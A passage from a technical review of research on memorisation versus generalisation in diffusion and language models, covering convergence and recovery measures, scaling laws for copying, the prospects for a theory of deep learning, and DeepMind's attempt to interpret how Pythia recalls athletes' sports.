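- Only at the end does it approach the empirical score and copy.

The loss can come this close to zero because a noisy input in many dimensions almost always reveals which example it came from. In the second phase, the network has overfitted but does not copy, because samples don't pass through the narrow corrections during generation. It has not learned the data distribution either, since even at its best such a network can generate only a Gaussian approximation to the data, which for photographs means blurry images. The paper suggests that real networks escape this limit because they learn features, have a suitable architecture or train on data with few underlying dimensions.

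### Two models that agree and miss the main factor

Kadkhodaie and colleagues treated agreement between models trained on disjoint data as evidence of generalisation. *Memorisation, convergence and generalisation in generative models* (Maillard and Goldt, 2026) shows that two models can agree almost perfectly without learning the most important factor in their data.

Their data come from a Gaussian distribution in $d$ dimensions with covariance

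$$\Sigma=I+\beta\,uu^{\top}.$$

The variance is 1 in every direction except $u$, where it is $1+\beta$. The direction $u$ represents a dominant factor, such as the lighting in a collection of portraits, and $\beta$ is its strength. The generative model estimates the covariance from $n$ examples and turns noise $z$ into a sample $\hat\Sigma^{1/2}z$. Maillard and Goldt then follow three quantities, each between 0 and 1:

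- Memorisation, $m$, is the similarity between a generated sample and the closest training example.
- Convergence, $q$, is the similarity between the samples that two models with separate training data generate from the same noise.
- Recovery, $Q$, is the similarity between the directions in which the two models' samples vary most.

When $d$ is much larger than $n$, memorisation is approximately $\sqrt{2\ln n/n}$, or 0.30 for 100 examples and 0.12 for 1,000. It disappears at a dataset size that does not depend on the number of dimensions. Convergence rises gradually as $n$ becomes comparable to $d$. With $\gamma=n/d$ for the number of samples per dimension, recovery is zero up to $\gamma=1/\beta^2$, and above that

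$$Q=\frac{\beta^{2}\gamma-1}{\beta(1+\beta\gamma)}.$$

A strong factor with $\beta=2$ becomes detectable above 0.25 samples per dimension, and a weak one with $\beta=0.5$ becomes detectable only above 4. For greyscale images of 64 by 64 pixels, these thresholds would be 1,024 and 16,384 images. The table gives the formulas' predictions.

| Samples per dimension | Convergence $q$ | Recovery $Q$ for $\beta=2$ | Recovery $Q$ for $\beta=0.5$ |
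|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.23 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0 |
| 16 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.67 |

At four samples per dimension, two models trained on separate samples of the weak-factor data produce nearly the same output from the same noise, yet their main directions are unrelated. The measure of convergence averages over all $d$ directions, so one direction among thousands barely affects it. Both models miss the factor because random fluctuations in a sample of this size create directions with an apparent variance of up to $(1+1/\sqrt4)^2=2.25$, and the real factor, with a variance of 1.5, does not stand out among them. Each model's main direction comes from the random fluctuations in its own training set.

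The two kinds of success correspond to different distances between the learned and true distributions. Convergence controls the Kullback–Leibler divergence per dimension, which adds up small mismatches everywhere. Recovery controls the largest mismatch along any single direction, once the factor is strong enough to dominate that mismatch. Maillard and Goldt also mention a simpler way agreement can mislead. If the data contain several distinct groups and both models learn the same few, their samples can match closely even though both miss the rest.

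### The test on real images

Real images do not fit the Gaussian model directly. Broad patterns of light and dark vary so much more than fine ones that two models can agree on the main direction after very few examples, so $Q$ is high even for small datasets. Maillard and Goldt therefore split images into waves of different frequencies, rescaled every wave to the same variance and looked for the strongest remaining correlation. The adjusted measure, $Q^*$, rose sharply at a particular dataset size for both CelebA faces and patches of ImageNet photographs. When they randomised the position of each wave in every CelebA image, which preserves the waves' strength but destroys the correlations between them, $Q^*$ stayed near zero while $q$ and $Q$ did not change.

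They found the same sharp rise in images generated by U-Nets they had trained on disjoint sets of faces, and in the images from Kadkhodaie and colleagues' original experiment. The unadjusted $Q$ was uninformative in both cases. This is good evidence that convergence and recovery are different events in real diffusion models too.

It does not show that the $1/\beta^2$ rule applies to photographs. For real images, Maillard and Goldt measured dataset size relative to image width, not the number of pixels. Like convergence, $Q^*$ cannot detect an error that both models share.

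### How limited data distort a denoiser

Wang and colleagues, who had traced much of the agreement between models to the data's mean and covariance, also calculated what happens when a model has to estimate the covariance from too few examples. They use random matrix theory, which describes the typical behaviour of large matrices with random entries. With only $n$ examples, the fraction of a pattern that the Wiener filter (the best linear denoiser) keeps falls on average from $v/(v+\sigma^2)$ to $v/(v+\kappa)$. Here $v$ is the pattern's variance, and $\kappa$ is larger than the true noise variance $\sigma^2$ and satisfies

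$$\kappa-\sigma^{2}=\frac{\kappa}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{d}\frac{v_k}{v_k+\kappa}.$$

The denoiser acts as though its input were noisier than it is. Suppose every pattern has variance 1, the noise variance is 0.1 and there are as many examples as dimensions. Then $\kappa$ is 0.37, and the denoiser keeps 73% of each pattern instead of 91%. With ten times as many examples, $\kappa$ is 0.11 and it keeps 90%. In real images, the denoiser loses the most from low-variance patterns, which carry fine detail, so generated images move towards the dataset average.

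The theory also predicts where two models with separate training data will disagree. At each noise level, disagreement along a pattern is proportional to $v/(v+\kappa)^2$, which is greatest when the pattern's variance $v$ equals the effective noise $\kappa$. The models therefore disagree most about the broad outline of a face at high noise and about fine detail at low noise. They need more data to agree on fine detail than on the outline.

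Wang and colleagues tested this on U-Nets and diffusion transformers trained on disjoint sets of 300 to 30,000 images. With up to 1,000 images, the networks mostly reproduced their training data, which the linear theory can't describe. With 3,000, the generated faces were no closer to the networks' own training images than to images in the other set. But they resembled the average face, with smooth skin and backgrounds, and their finer patterns varied too little. This shortfall disappeared only at about 30,000 images, so in these experiments the networks needed roughly ten times as much data to reproduce the full variation as to stop copying.

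The theory predicted disagreement less well. For U-Nets trained on 30,000 faces, its ranking of starting noises by how much the resulting images would differ had a correlation of 0.33 with the real ranking. The networks also disagreed far more than predicted, which Wang and colleagues attribute to non-linear effects that the theory leaves out.

### How much a sample reveals about the training set

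Pai, Stančević and colleagues (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Scaling Laws for Generative Diffusion Training*, turn agreement between models into a single number. Imagine training many models on different random datasets from the same source, picking one and generating an image. Model information is the mutual information between the choice of model and the image:

$$I_{\text{m}}=I(\Phi;\hat X),$$

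where $\Phi$ is the model and $\hat X$ the image. If there were only two models and each copied its own training data, one image would reveal which model made it, and the information would be $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats. If the two generated the same distribution, it would be zero.

Mutual information is usually very hard to estimate for images. Pai and colleagues show that it falls, as noise is added to the image, at a rate proportional to the average squared difference between a model's own score and the combined score of all the models. They therefore estimate it by computing these differences from trained networks and adding them up over the noise levels. Four models per setting were enough, and estimates from ten were almost the same.

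They trained networks of four sizes, with 6.7 to 83 million parameters, on 10 to 100,000 ImageNet images. Model information was high and nearly constant at dataset sizes where the networks copied. It dropped around a critical dataset size, which was larger for larger networks. Beyond that size, it fell in proportion to $1/N$ towards a floor set by randomness in training and errors in the estimate.

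Copying fell to half at about a quarter of the critical size and stopped just above it, but image quality did not improve steadily as the dataset grew. FID improved while the networks were still copying, because a larger set of copies covers more of the data. Just after copying stopped, FID worsened to a local peak, where the images were new but blurred, and it improved again only with more data. This is the clearest evidence that a network can stop copying without achieving fidelity. This peak appears as the dataset grows, whereas Marion and Wu's appears during a single training run, so the two may have different causes.

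Pai and colleagues then used results from the three smaller network sizes to predict how the largest would perform when trained on 250,000 images, more than in any of their earlier runs. Model information was within 7% of the prediction and FID within 15%. As predicted, no samples were copies. Developers could use small runs like these to estimate how much data a larger model needs.

Pai and colleagues show that the error in the learned score has two parts: differences between the models and an error the models share. Model information measures only the differences, so a group of networks that all generated the same blurry faces would score well. In their experiments, low model information accompanied good FID, but all the networks had the same basic design, and a different architecture could introduce a different shared error.

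### Why equal loss leaves a language model's behaviour open

These methods are hard to apply to text. Wang and colleagues note that a language model usually picks each token at random, so no fixed starting noise determines its whole output. Maillard and Goldt call the extension to text models perhaps the most important open question from their work.

Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that two language models may both learn the distribution of their training text perfectly and still respond differently to prompts that never occur in it, because the loss does not determine what they do with such prompts. More data from the same source cannot settle how a model will respond to them.

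They demonstrate this with an artificial language whose sentences are some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. Every sentence therefore follows two rules. The first is that it has as many a's as b's, and the second is that no a comes after a b. The prompt "abaa" already breaks the second rule, so no sentence in the language begins with it, and the loss is the same whatever the model writes next. The model could still follow the first rule by adding two b's.

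A transformer trained on this language did so for 43.7% of such prompts, compared with none before training. Reizinger and colleagues then trained two more models with extra examples that either encouraged or discouraged this behaviour. All three models reached the same lowest loss on unseen text but followed the first rule at very different rates. The loss therefore can't explain the 43.7% rate, which must come from the inductive bias of the network and its training.

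Almost any prompt has some chance of occurring in real text, so one could object that the true distribution does settle the matter. Reizinger and colleagues reply that rare prompts have too little effect on the loss. Suppose one kind of prompt makes up one billionth of all text, with a right answer of probability 0.6 and a wrong one of probability 0.4. A model that swaps these probabilities would prefer the wrong answer every time, but its average loss would rise by only about $8\times10^{-11}$ nats.

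They apply such a swap to in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. For one family of artificial text distributions in which this ability provably exists, they prove that another distribution can be arbitrarily close and still fail on sufficiently long prompts of examples. Even two models with identical outputs can differ after further training, because their weights differ.

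The argument shows that the loss allows models to differ, but not how often real models do. Reizinger and colleagues had to train two of their three models to behave differently, and models trained in similar ways may share biases. Also, no continuation of "abaa" is correct, so a model that ignores the first rule when continuing it has not failed to learn the language.

This problem affects diffusion models that work without prompts less, because their loss covers every possible input. But very unlikely inputs hardly affect that loss either, and a text-to-image model given a new kind of caption is in much the same position as a language model given an unfamiliar prompt.

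## Whether an accepted theory of generative learning is in reach

Researchers can now predict roughly when a small image model will start copying its training images, but not what it will have learned by then. They disagree about whether one theory could ever explain both. The organisers of *Foundations of Deep Generative Models*, a workshop at the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, list memorisation and generalisation among the problems that still limit the reliability and interpretability of diffusion and language models.

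Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) are optimistic in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, published in April. They admit that present understanding "remains primitive" and that engineers still find training methods largely by trial and error, with theory playing little part in their daily work. But they think the obstacle is complexity rather than missing information. A researcher knows a network's architecture, data, loss and update rule, and can record every weight at every step, which is more complete access than most sciences have to what they study.

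### Five kinds of evidence

Simon and colleagues cite five bodies of work, beginning with simplified networks that theorists can solve exactly. A deep linear network, for example, applies no nonlinear function between its layers. Andrew Saxe and colleagues showed in 2014 that such a network learns the strongest patterns in its data first. The smallest version has two weights, $a$ and $b$, whose product $u=ab$ has to reach a target strength $s$. If the weights start equal and the steps are small, the product grows as

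$$\frac{du}{dt}=2u(s-u).$$

The product starts at 0.001 and reaches half its target after about 1.3 units of time when $s$ is 3, and after about 3.5 when $s$ is 1. Garnier-Brun and colleagues proposed that diffusion models learn in a similar order, with coarse structure first and fine detail later.

Other results assume a network with infinitely many units in each layer, which often simplifies the mathematics. The scale of the network's initial output determines whether its internal features hardly change during training (the "lazy" regime) or adapt to the data (the "rich" regime). The main calculations of memorisation time assume the lazy regime, since Bonnaire and colleagues used fixed random features and Favero and colleagues used kernel regression. Simon and colleagues note that lazy networks often need more data than real ones, so these calculations may underestimate how quickly a model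 generalises.

Simple laws also describe quantities averaged over a whole network, and the best known are scaling laws. Within one family of models, the loss on unseen data falls as a power of the amount of data, the number of parameters and the amount of computation. No one can yet calculate the exponents in advance for realistic models.

Theory has had its clearest practical success with hyperparameters, the settings that developers choose before training. Under the usual scheme, the best learning rate falls as a transformer gets wider, so developers must search for it again at each size. A rule called maximal update parameterisation (μP) adjusts the learning rate and initial weights for width, so the best base learning rate stays nearly constant. Developers can then tune a small model and reuse its settings in a large one.

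The last body of work concerns behaviour that very different systems share. In one experiment, three kinds of diffusion model, two based on U-Nets and one on a transformer, generated nearly identical images from the same noise. If the details of a system don't affect its behaviour, a simple explanation may cover many systems. But systems can also share mistakes. In Maillard and Goldt's example, two models agreed closely and both missed the main factor in their data.

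### What learning mechanics would predict

Simon and colleagues call the theory they expect "learning mechanics", partly by analogy with statistical mechanics, which predicts the pressure of a gas without following each molecule. Theorists would start from the equations of training and predict averages, such as how fast the loss falls or how the learning rate affects the solution, without trying to account for every weight. Simon and colleagues expect the theory to fail for some small or hand-built networks. Such a theory might predict, for example, that 2% of a model's samples will be copies after a given number of training steps, without explaining how the model reproduces a particular photograph.

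Much of the existing work assumes that a finite network approximates an infinitely large one, which Simon and colleagues call the discretisation hypothesis. If so, shrinking a network saves computation but generally makes it perform worse. The hypothesis would be false if small networks had a general advantage that could not be achieved any other way. The capacity view of memorisation, on which models generalise when they are too small to store their data, comes close to implying such an advantage. But stopping training early also prevents large networks from copying their data, and in Marion and Wu's experiments the larger networks produced better images before they began to memorise. So far, the evidence from diffusion models fits the hypothesis.

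### Objections and replies

Some object that large language models are too complex for any theory built from first principles. Simon and colleagues reply that theories of parts can be useful long before anyone has a theory of the whole, as scaling laws and μP already are. Others say the field needs a theory of data instead. Simon and colleagues answer that it needs both, because a theory has to describe the structure in the data and how a network learns it.

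Some critics ask why people should build a theory if AI will soon understand itself. Simon and colleagues expect human experts to stay involved during a transition, and they argue that people overseeing AI systems need a theory that people can follow. The oversight argument is stronger, because how long experts stay involved depends on how quickly AI improves at research.

*Quick Paper Review*, a blog post about the paper, finds the case for some kind of theory stronger than the case for a broad or useful one. The reviewer complains that researchers have mainly used learning mechanics to "retrodict known empirical phenomena", or explain results they already had. μP is the main exception, but researchers can also derive such rules from experiments or simple toy models, and engineers told the reviewer that academic theory had not helped them with language models. The reviewer also thinks the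 paper's title promises too much, because learning mechanics offers "no hope to understand the algorithms learned by any particular network".

A commenter on the review concludes instead that if sophisticated theories of the learning process explain so little about leading language models, the relevant complexity probably lies in the data. The reviewer replies that generalisation also depends on the learner, since a rock learns nothing from any dataset, and asks why a theory of data would be more useful. A researcher who likes the programme writes in *Thoughts on learning mechanics* that no theory of data has yet been satisfying.

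Experiments on image models suggest that a theory of generative learning has to account for both the data and the architecture. Lukoianov and colleagues show that the data matter in an experiment with coloured letters, and Kadkhodaie and colleagues use rearranged faces to show that the architecture matters too.

Theory is further behind for language models. In the survey *Beyond the Black Box*, Gan, Ren and colleagues (2026) call understanding of them "disproportionately nascent". They attribute this to the models' size and the many behaviours that appear only at large scale, and describe the research as scattered across separate topics. In the AI Alignment Forum discussion *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, a contributor argues that theorists now have scaling laws and some rough limiting cases, but barely any account of how training produces capable systems.

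The charge that theory explains results only after the fact is only partly fair to research on diffusion models. Favero and colleagues predicted when a network would begin to copy a larger dataset, and Pai and colleagues predicted the copying rate and image quality of a larger network before they trained it. But both teams had to take the constants in their formulas from smaller runs of the same kind.

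### What each explanation covers

| Explanation | What it predicts | Where researchers have tested it | What it does not address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited capacity | Copying stops when the data outgrow the network | Small image models; language models trained on random strings and short web passages | Why networks with room to spare generate new images; which texts a language model stores |
| Late memorisation | Copying begins after a time proportional to the number of training examples | Image networks of up to about 500 million parameters; fine-tuned Stable Diffusion; a small masked text model | Large text-to-image models trained from scratch; autoregressive language models; why early samples look good |
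| Large learning rates | Training cannot settle on the empirical score | Mainly one- and two-dimensional data | Text; the quality of images; behaviour before training settles |
| Local patches | Which image a network generates from given noise | Small images without text prompts | Late training; captions; long-range structure; text |
| Useful storage of rare examples | Memorising single examples improves predictions on similar ones | Image classifiers | How a generator shows a rare subject in new ways |
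| Associative memory | Some new images recur as a model shifts from copying to generalising | Small image models; text diffusion models | How much a given network smooths the landscape |
| Pai and colleagues' scaling law | How copying and image quality change with network and dataset size | Image networks of up to 83 million parameters, without prompts | Where its constants come from; training time; errors that all models share |

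Nearly all of these explanations leave out fine-tuning. Their mathematics describes training from scratch, whereas a network being fine-tuned starts with useful features. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that language models stay close to the lazy regime during fine-tuning. Kernel theory may therefore describe fine-tuning better than it describes the original training. Favero and colleagues found that fine-tuned Stable Diffusion follows the scaling their kernel theory predicts, but they found the same scaling in networks trained from scratch, so their results don't show whether the theory fits fine-tuning better.

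For text, it is unclear even how to count the training examples. Gan and colleagues describe research on "mosaic memory", which found that language models can assemble a memorised passage from several partly overlapping ones. A passage that occurs once may therefore have many partial copies, and anyone proposing a law based on the number of repetitions would have to decide how much each partial copy counts.

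### Why the explanations do not yet combine

A full theory would have to explain how data, capacity, training time and architecture interact. Hunt and colleagues know of no theory that locates the switch between memorising and generalising for arbitrary architectures and data. Their own theory leaves out learning dynamics, and Bonnaire and colleagues' diagram applies to one architecture at a time. Marion and Wu used only U-Nets because architectures are hard to compare in a controlled way.

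The way Pai and colleagues built their law relating capacity and data shows how much is still missing from the theory. They started from Gaussian data in $d$ dimensions, where the switch from memorisation to generalisation comes at exactly $N=d$ training examples. With fewer examples, the learned distribution has no variance in some directions. With many more, the information that a sample reveals about the training set falls as $d^2/4N$. Real networks switch gradually, over more than a tenfold range of dataset sizes, so they assumed that the data contain many groups of directions, each with its own switching point, and fitted nine constants to their measurements. The Gaussian theory did help, because a generic S-shaped curve fitted worse. But they do not explain how architecture and learning dynamics produce the constants.

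### Experiments that change one cause at a time

Many experiments change two causes at once. In *Probing Cosmology with Diffusion Models* (2026), every network had the same training budget, so those with small datasets trained on each image many more times. As the dataset grew from 512 to 1,024 images, the share of generated images that were new rose from 33.8% to 100% for one U-Net and from 17.4% to 83.6% for a larger one. The paper acknowledges that the dataset size at which a network switches from memorising to generating new images partly reflects the training budget.

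Comparisons of network size can have a similar problem. Pham found that a larger U-Net still copied training examples at dataset sizes where a smaller one had stopped, and attributed this to capacity. But larger networks also memorise faster. In *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026), a network of width 4,096 memorised more than 95% of its training examples within 4,000 passes through the data, while one of width 256 had memorised barely 10% after 100,000 passes. If researchers stop both networks at the same point in training, they can mistake a difference in speed for a difference in capacity.

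Longer training runs could separate the effects of training time and network capacity on copying. Researchers would train networks of several sizes on the same datasets until copying levelled off, and record when it began and how much each network copied. If capacity sets a limit, copying should never begin above some dataset size, whereas if only time matters, it should always begin eventually, after a delay proportional to the number of images. Bonnaire and colleagues expect copying to be delayed on smaller datasets and never to begin on larger ones, but even 11 million training steps were not enough to confirm the limit.

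Training on images with shuffled pixels could isolate the role of architecture. Shuffling every image's pixels in the same way leaves the dataset size and the network unchanged, but makes the images much harder for a convolutional network to learn. If copying began at the same time on shuffled faces as on unshuffled ones, but the samples before that point were much worse, training time would explain the absence of copying and architecture would explain the quality of the new images. If copying began much sooner on shuffled faces, architecture would also be helping to prevent copying.

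Memorisation depended on how often the network had seen each image in Marion and Wu's runs, but in earlier runs it depended on the number of weight updates. Learning mechanics may help to explain the difference. According to theory that Simon and colleagues review, ordinary stochastic gradient descent follows nearly the same path if one doubles both the batch size and the learning rate and halves the number of steps. For adaptive optimisers such as Adam, which Marion and Wu used, the learning rate should grow only with the square root of the batch size. Repeating one set of runs with both kinds of optimiser would show whether the choice of optimiser accounts for the disagreement.

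### Predicting memorisation at full scale

*Thoughts on learning mechanics* explains that predicting the exponent of a scaling law would be a good test of a theory because this single number reflects the data, the architecture and the training algorithm. For memorisation, the comparable number is the number of training steps per image before copying begins. Existing theory does not predict it for real networks, and in experiments it has ranged from 16 or less to about 300.

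At 16 steps per image, a model trained on two billion images, about as many as Stable Diffusion had, would begin to copy after roughly 32 billion steps, or 320 million for an image that appears 100 times in the training set. Stable Diffusion's developers trained it for far fewer steps than that, yet Carlini and colleagues, in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), extracted dozens of its training images, most with at least 100 near-duplicates. The figure of 16 steps per image, which comes from small models, evidently doesn't carry over. Captions could be one reason, because a specific caption can identify an image, and batch size could be another. To predict copying in such a model before training it, a theory would have to include the size of each effect.

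An accepted theory would also have to describe networks partway through training, since developers stop long before the loss reaches its minimum. Marion and Wu suggest adapting central flows, a method that approximates the jagged path of gradient descent by a smooth one with a penalty on loss curvature. According to Simon and colleagues, central flows match the training of realistic networks well when each step uses the whole dataset. Theorists have not fully extended them to random batches, which most diffusion training uses.

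### Measuring novelty and fidelity separately

Gegenfurtner and colleagues consider it unresolved whether diffusion models "truly generalise at all". Their doubt is too strong if generalising only means producing new images, but reasonable if the images must also match the true distribution, which researchers cannot measure directly for photographs. Marion and Wu want measures that detect copying, remain reliable for high-dimensional data and have a known relation to standard statistical distances.

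Pai and colleagues prove a result of this kind for novelty. If $I$ is the model information, the amount that a sample reveals about which model produced it, then on average over training sets

$$P(\text{copy})\le P(\text{match by chance})+\sqrt{1-e^{-I}}.$$

The chance term is how often the average model, trained on other data from the same source, would produce an image that counts as a copy. If $I$ is 0.01 nats, copying can exceed chance by at most 10 percentage points. At 0.1 nats the margin is 31 points, so the guarantee is useful only when the information is very small. The guarantee also doesn't cover fidelity, because models that all generated the same static would satisfy it.

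Text-to-image models may allow a test of both fidelity and novelty. Marion and Wu suggest measuring the models' fidelity on prompts not seen in training. A copied training image would seldom match an unusual new prompt, so high fidelity would also be evidence of novelty. Artificial grammars are another option because their rules determine which outputs are valid, but success on a grammar may not carry over to photographs.

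### How learning theory and interpretability could divide the work

Simon and colleagues compare learning mechanics to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology. Interpretability researchers look inside a trained network for features, which represent properties of the input, and circuits, which are groups of components that carry out a computation. They usually assume that a feature corresponds to a direction in the network's internal activity, that features and circuits occupy a limited part of the network, that only a small share of them are active on any one input, and that complex computations combine simpler ones. Theorists could state these assumptions exactly and work out when training produces networks that satisfy them.

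Theorists could also explain how circuits form. Interpretability researchers have already studied this for grokking and for induction heads, which are components of language models that continue a pattern from earlier in the text. In return, interpretability researchers give theorists specific findings to explain. For example, they found that networks trained on modular arithmetic represent numbers as waves, and theorists have since modelled mathematically how this arises.

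*Quick Paper Review* argues that simpler work has helped interpretability more. Toy models of superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units by letting the features overlap, led to tools that at least one leading AI company uses in production. These models needed far less mathematics than the theory behind μP.

A learning theory could predict how many examples a model will memorise, which kinds it will memorise first and how long this will take. Interpretability researchers would then have to find out whether a particular output was memorised and which components produced it. Their assumption that circuits occupy a limited part of the network is especially important because a model might use the same weights for a memorised passage and for ordinary grammar. The theory could also predict when this sharing will occur, and researchers could test the prediction by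 changing those weights.

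## Whether memorised facts can be explained step by step

Language models answer many questions by recalling facts that can't be derived from a rule, such as which sport an athlete plays. In December 2023, Neel Nanda, Senthooran Rajamanoharan, János Kramár and Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind published *Fact Finding*, a series of posts about their attempt to work out how a model does this. They mostly failed, and they came to suspect that memorisation itself was as much the reason as their tools were. The series is still the main statement of the pessimistic view that memorised facts may not be explainable step by step.

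The team studied Pythia 2.8B, a larger relative of the model in Eichin and colleagues' experiments. They gave it prompts such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" for 1,500 athletes in baseball, basketball and American football. A transformer alternates between attention layers, which move information from one token to another, and feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. Interpretability researchers usually use "neurons" to mean the hidden units of the feed-forward layers.

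The team switched off parts of the model to trace the lookup to five early feed-forward layers with about 50,000 neurons in total. For athletes whose names have two tokens, the input to these layers is a list of numbers for the first name added to a list for the surname. The output gives a score for each of the three sports. On a filtered set of names, this subnetwork picks the right sport 86% of the time. The team still had to explain how the weights turn a name into a sport.

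### Two guesses about the mechanism

The parts of a name are misleading. Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both played basketball, but that is no reason to think that Michael Duncan does. The model has to detect the combination, which a single neuron can do:

$$\text{output}=\max(0,\;m+j-1).$$

Here $m$ is 1 if the first name is Michael and 0 otherwise, and $j$ is 1 if the surname is Jordan and 0 otherwise. The output is 1 for Michael Jordan and 0 for Michael Smith or Keith Jordan.

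Using one neuron per athlete would be wasteful, so the team's simplest guess was that each neuron detects several athletes and each athlete activates several neurons. A neuron that detects both Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan would also respond to "Tim Jordan", but different neurons would make different errors, which would largely cancel out. The team called this single-step detokenisation, because each neuron goes directly from the tokens of a name to facts about the person.

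Their other guess, hash and lookup, has two stages. Early layers turn each name into a scrambled code that is unlike the code for any other name, even one that shares a surname. Later layers match the codes to sports. The scrambling helps because any neuron that merely adds up evidence from the two parts of a name obeys

$$f(\text{Michael Jordan})+f(\text{Tim Duncan})=f(\text{Michael Duncan})+f(\text{Tim Jordan}).$$

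If it responds to both basketball players, it must also respond to at least one of the mixed names.

| Guess | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Single step | The five layers work independently | Cutting the connections between layers damaged recall |
| Single step | The same neurons supply every fact about a person | Across nine facts about Michael Jordan, the neurons' effects were almost uncorrelated |
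| Single step | Neurons that write the sport also detect the name | They did about 23% of the detecting themselves |
| Hash and lookup | Early layers contain no information about the sport | The information increased fairly smoothly from layer to layer |
| Hash and lookup | Early layers treat known and unknown names alike | Known names produced larger outputs |
| Hash and lookup | Early layers break up the sum of the two names | They went 60% to 70% of the way |

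The 23% comes from a measure of how strongly a neuron responds to a combination beyond its response to the parts. For Michael Jordan, it is

$$E(\text{Michael Jordan})-E(\text{other Jordans})-E(\text{other Michaels})+E(\text{neither}),$$

where $E$ is the neuron's average activity. A neuron that adds its evidence scores zero, and one that detects the combination scores above zero. For a typical athlete, most of this effect had already arisen in earlier layers by the time it reached the neurons that write the sport.

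To test for scrambling, the team took two known names $A$ and $B$, swapped their surnames to get $C$ and $D$, and compared the layer's outputs $f$ with those for two unrelated unknown names, $C'$ and $D'$:

$$\frac{\lVert f(A)+f(B)-f(C)-f(D)\rVert}{\lVert f(A)+f(B)-f(C')-f(D')\rVert}.$$

The ratio is 0 for a layer that only adds and close to 1 for one that scrambles completely. The trained layers mostly scored 0.6 to 0.7, while the same layers with shuffled weights scored 0.2 to 0.4, so training had evidently increased the scrambling.

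These results rule out the strict form of both guesses. They still allow a looser version of hash and lookup, in which the early layers mainly scramble names but also pick up some information about the sport. This version is hard to test because almost any result fits it. In one experiment, the team tried to remove from each athlete's internal representation everything it shared with those of other athletes. One neuron could still partly separate baseball players from the rest, which seemed to support a separate entry for each person. The team later realised that their procedure does not necessarily remove all the shared information, so the result could not distinguish between the explanations.

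That neuron was the easiest part to interpret that the team found. It was more active for baseball players than for other people, and as a detector on its own it scored 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Replacing its activity with its average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. But it also responded to "External" in the Wikipedia heading "External links", and it explained only a small part of the lookup. The team also trained networks with one or two feed-forward layers to map pairs of integers to random labels, and found them no easier to interpret. The difficulty is therefore unlikely to come only from the messiness of a real language model.

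### Why the parts of a lookup may mean nothing

The fourth post in the Google DeepMind series argues that the researchers should have expected this. It defines a pure memorisation task as one where known examples don't help with a new one, except by showing how common each answer is. For instance, knowing LeBron James's team is little help in guessing Donovan Mitchell's.

A microfeature, such as being Michael Jordan, belongs to one example or a small cluster of them, while a macrofeature, such as having the first name George, belongs to many. If a macrofeature of the input helped to predict the answer, a learner could use it on new examples, and the task would not be pure memorisation. The network therefore has only microfeatures and irrelevant macrofeatures to work with. Irrelevant macrofeatures such as "first name is George" can still be detected after all five layers, because each layer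 adds its output to its input. "Plays basketball" is a relevant macrofeature, but it is the answer itself and becomes available only after the lookup.

A circuit explanation breaks a computation into steps, each with a meaningful intermediate result. In a pure lookup, the relevant intermediate results can only be mixtures of microfeatures. The team concludes that the only complete explanation of such a lookup is a full list of the table's entries.

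Any neuron can be described in this way. If it outputs 3 for LeBron James and 1 for Aaron Judge, the description begins

$$3\times[\text{is LeBron James}]+1\times[\text{is Aaron Judge}]+\cdots$$

and continues through every name in the dataset. This is exactly correct and tells us nothing that the list of outputs did not. An invented example with two neurons shows how such lists can still add up to the right answers. Positive totals mean basketball and negative totals mean baseball.

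| Athlete | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Total | Sport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeBron James | 3 | −1 | 2 | Basketball |
| Tim Duncan | −1 | 3 | 2 | Basketball |
| Aaron Judge | 1 | −2 | −1 | Baseball |
| George Brett | −2 | 1 | −1 | Baseball |

Neuron 1 is positive for James and Judge, who play different sports, and neuron 2 is positive for Duncan and Brett, who also play different sports. Neither neuron has a meaning related to the task, but their sum always gives the right answer. Training only has to find numbers whose sums give the right answer for each athlete.

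A network that generalises can also be described as a sum of lookup tables if it has finitely many possible inputs, as a digit classifier does when restricted to the 70,000 images of MNIST. But one of the classifier's neurons may respond to images with a vertical edge on the left. That description is much shorter than a list of thousands of images, and it also applies to images outside the list. The argument is really that pure memorisation has no such shorter description, much as Li argued that arbitrary facts cannot be compressed.

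This argument is convincing about the contents of the table but not about how the network stores it. With three equally common sports, the answers for 1,500 athletes take at most about 2,400 bits, or 300 bytes, but it remains unexplained how five layers with roughly 250 million weights hold those answers among everything else they do. A storage scheme can be understandable even if it has no meaningful intermediate values. For example, a programmer can fully explain a hash table, which stores data under scrambled codes, even though the code for any particular name means nothing.

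The team considers whether each neuron might make a weak, independent prediction and the network might add up these predictions, as in the machine learning method called bagging. They argue that researchers have no efficient way to search for such schemes, because every one they reject has many close variants that are harder to test. They add that even a confirmed scheme might be of little practical use if its intermediate steps have no meaning. They are more interested in why a model gives an answer than in how it computes one. One way to study why is to use influence functions to trace the answer to training examples.

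### Rules with exceptions

Few real facts exactly fit the definition of pure memorisation. Many lookup tasks, such as forming English plurals, combine a rule with exceptions, and the team calls these "memorisation with rules of thumb". Interpretability researchers can look for a macrofeature that corresponds to the rule, but they do not expect to explain the exceptions, which are pure lookup.

Facts can also predict each other. A learner that has stored that an athlete plays for the Chicago Bulls doesn't need to store the sport separately. For Michael Jordan, though, different facts mostly depended on different neurons. The only moderate correlation was between the year he entered the professional league and the year of an Olympic appearance, which may reflect that both answers are years. This is some evidence against a shared entry for each person, but it comes from a single athlete.

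The team chose the sports task because it seemed close to pure memorisation, but rules of thumb also help. A simple classifier that saw only the sum of the two name tokens was right for about half of the held-out athletes, compared with a third by chance. Some names are distinctive enough to reveal the sport, and a name's cultural origin may also help. The gap between 50% and the subnetwork's 86% roughly indicates how much depends on knowing the individual athlete.

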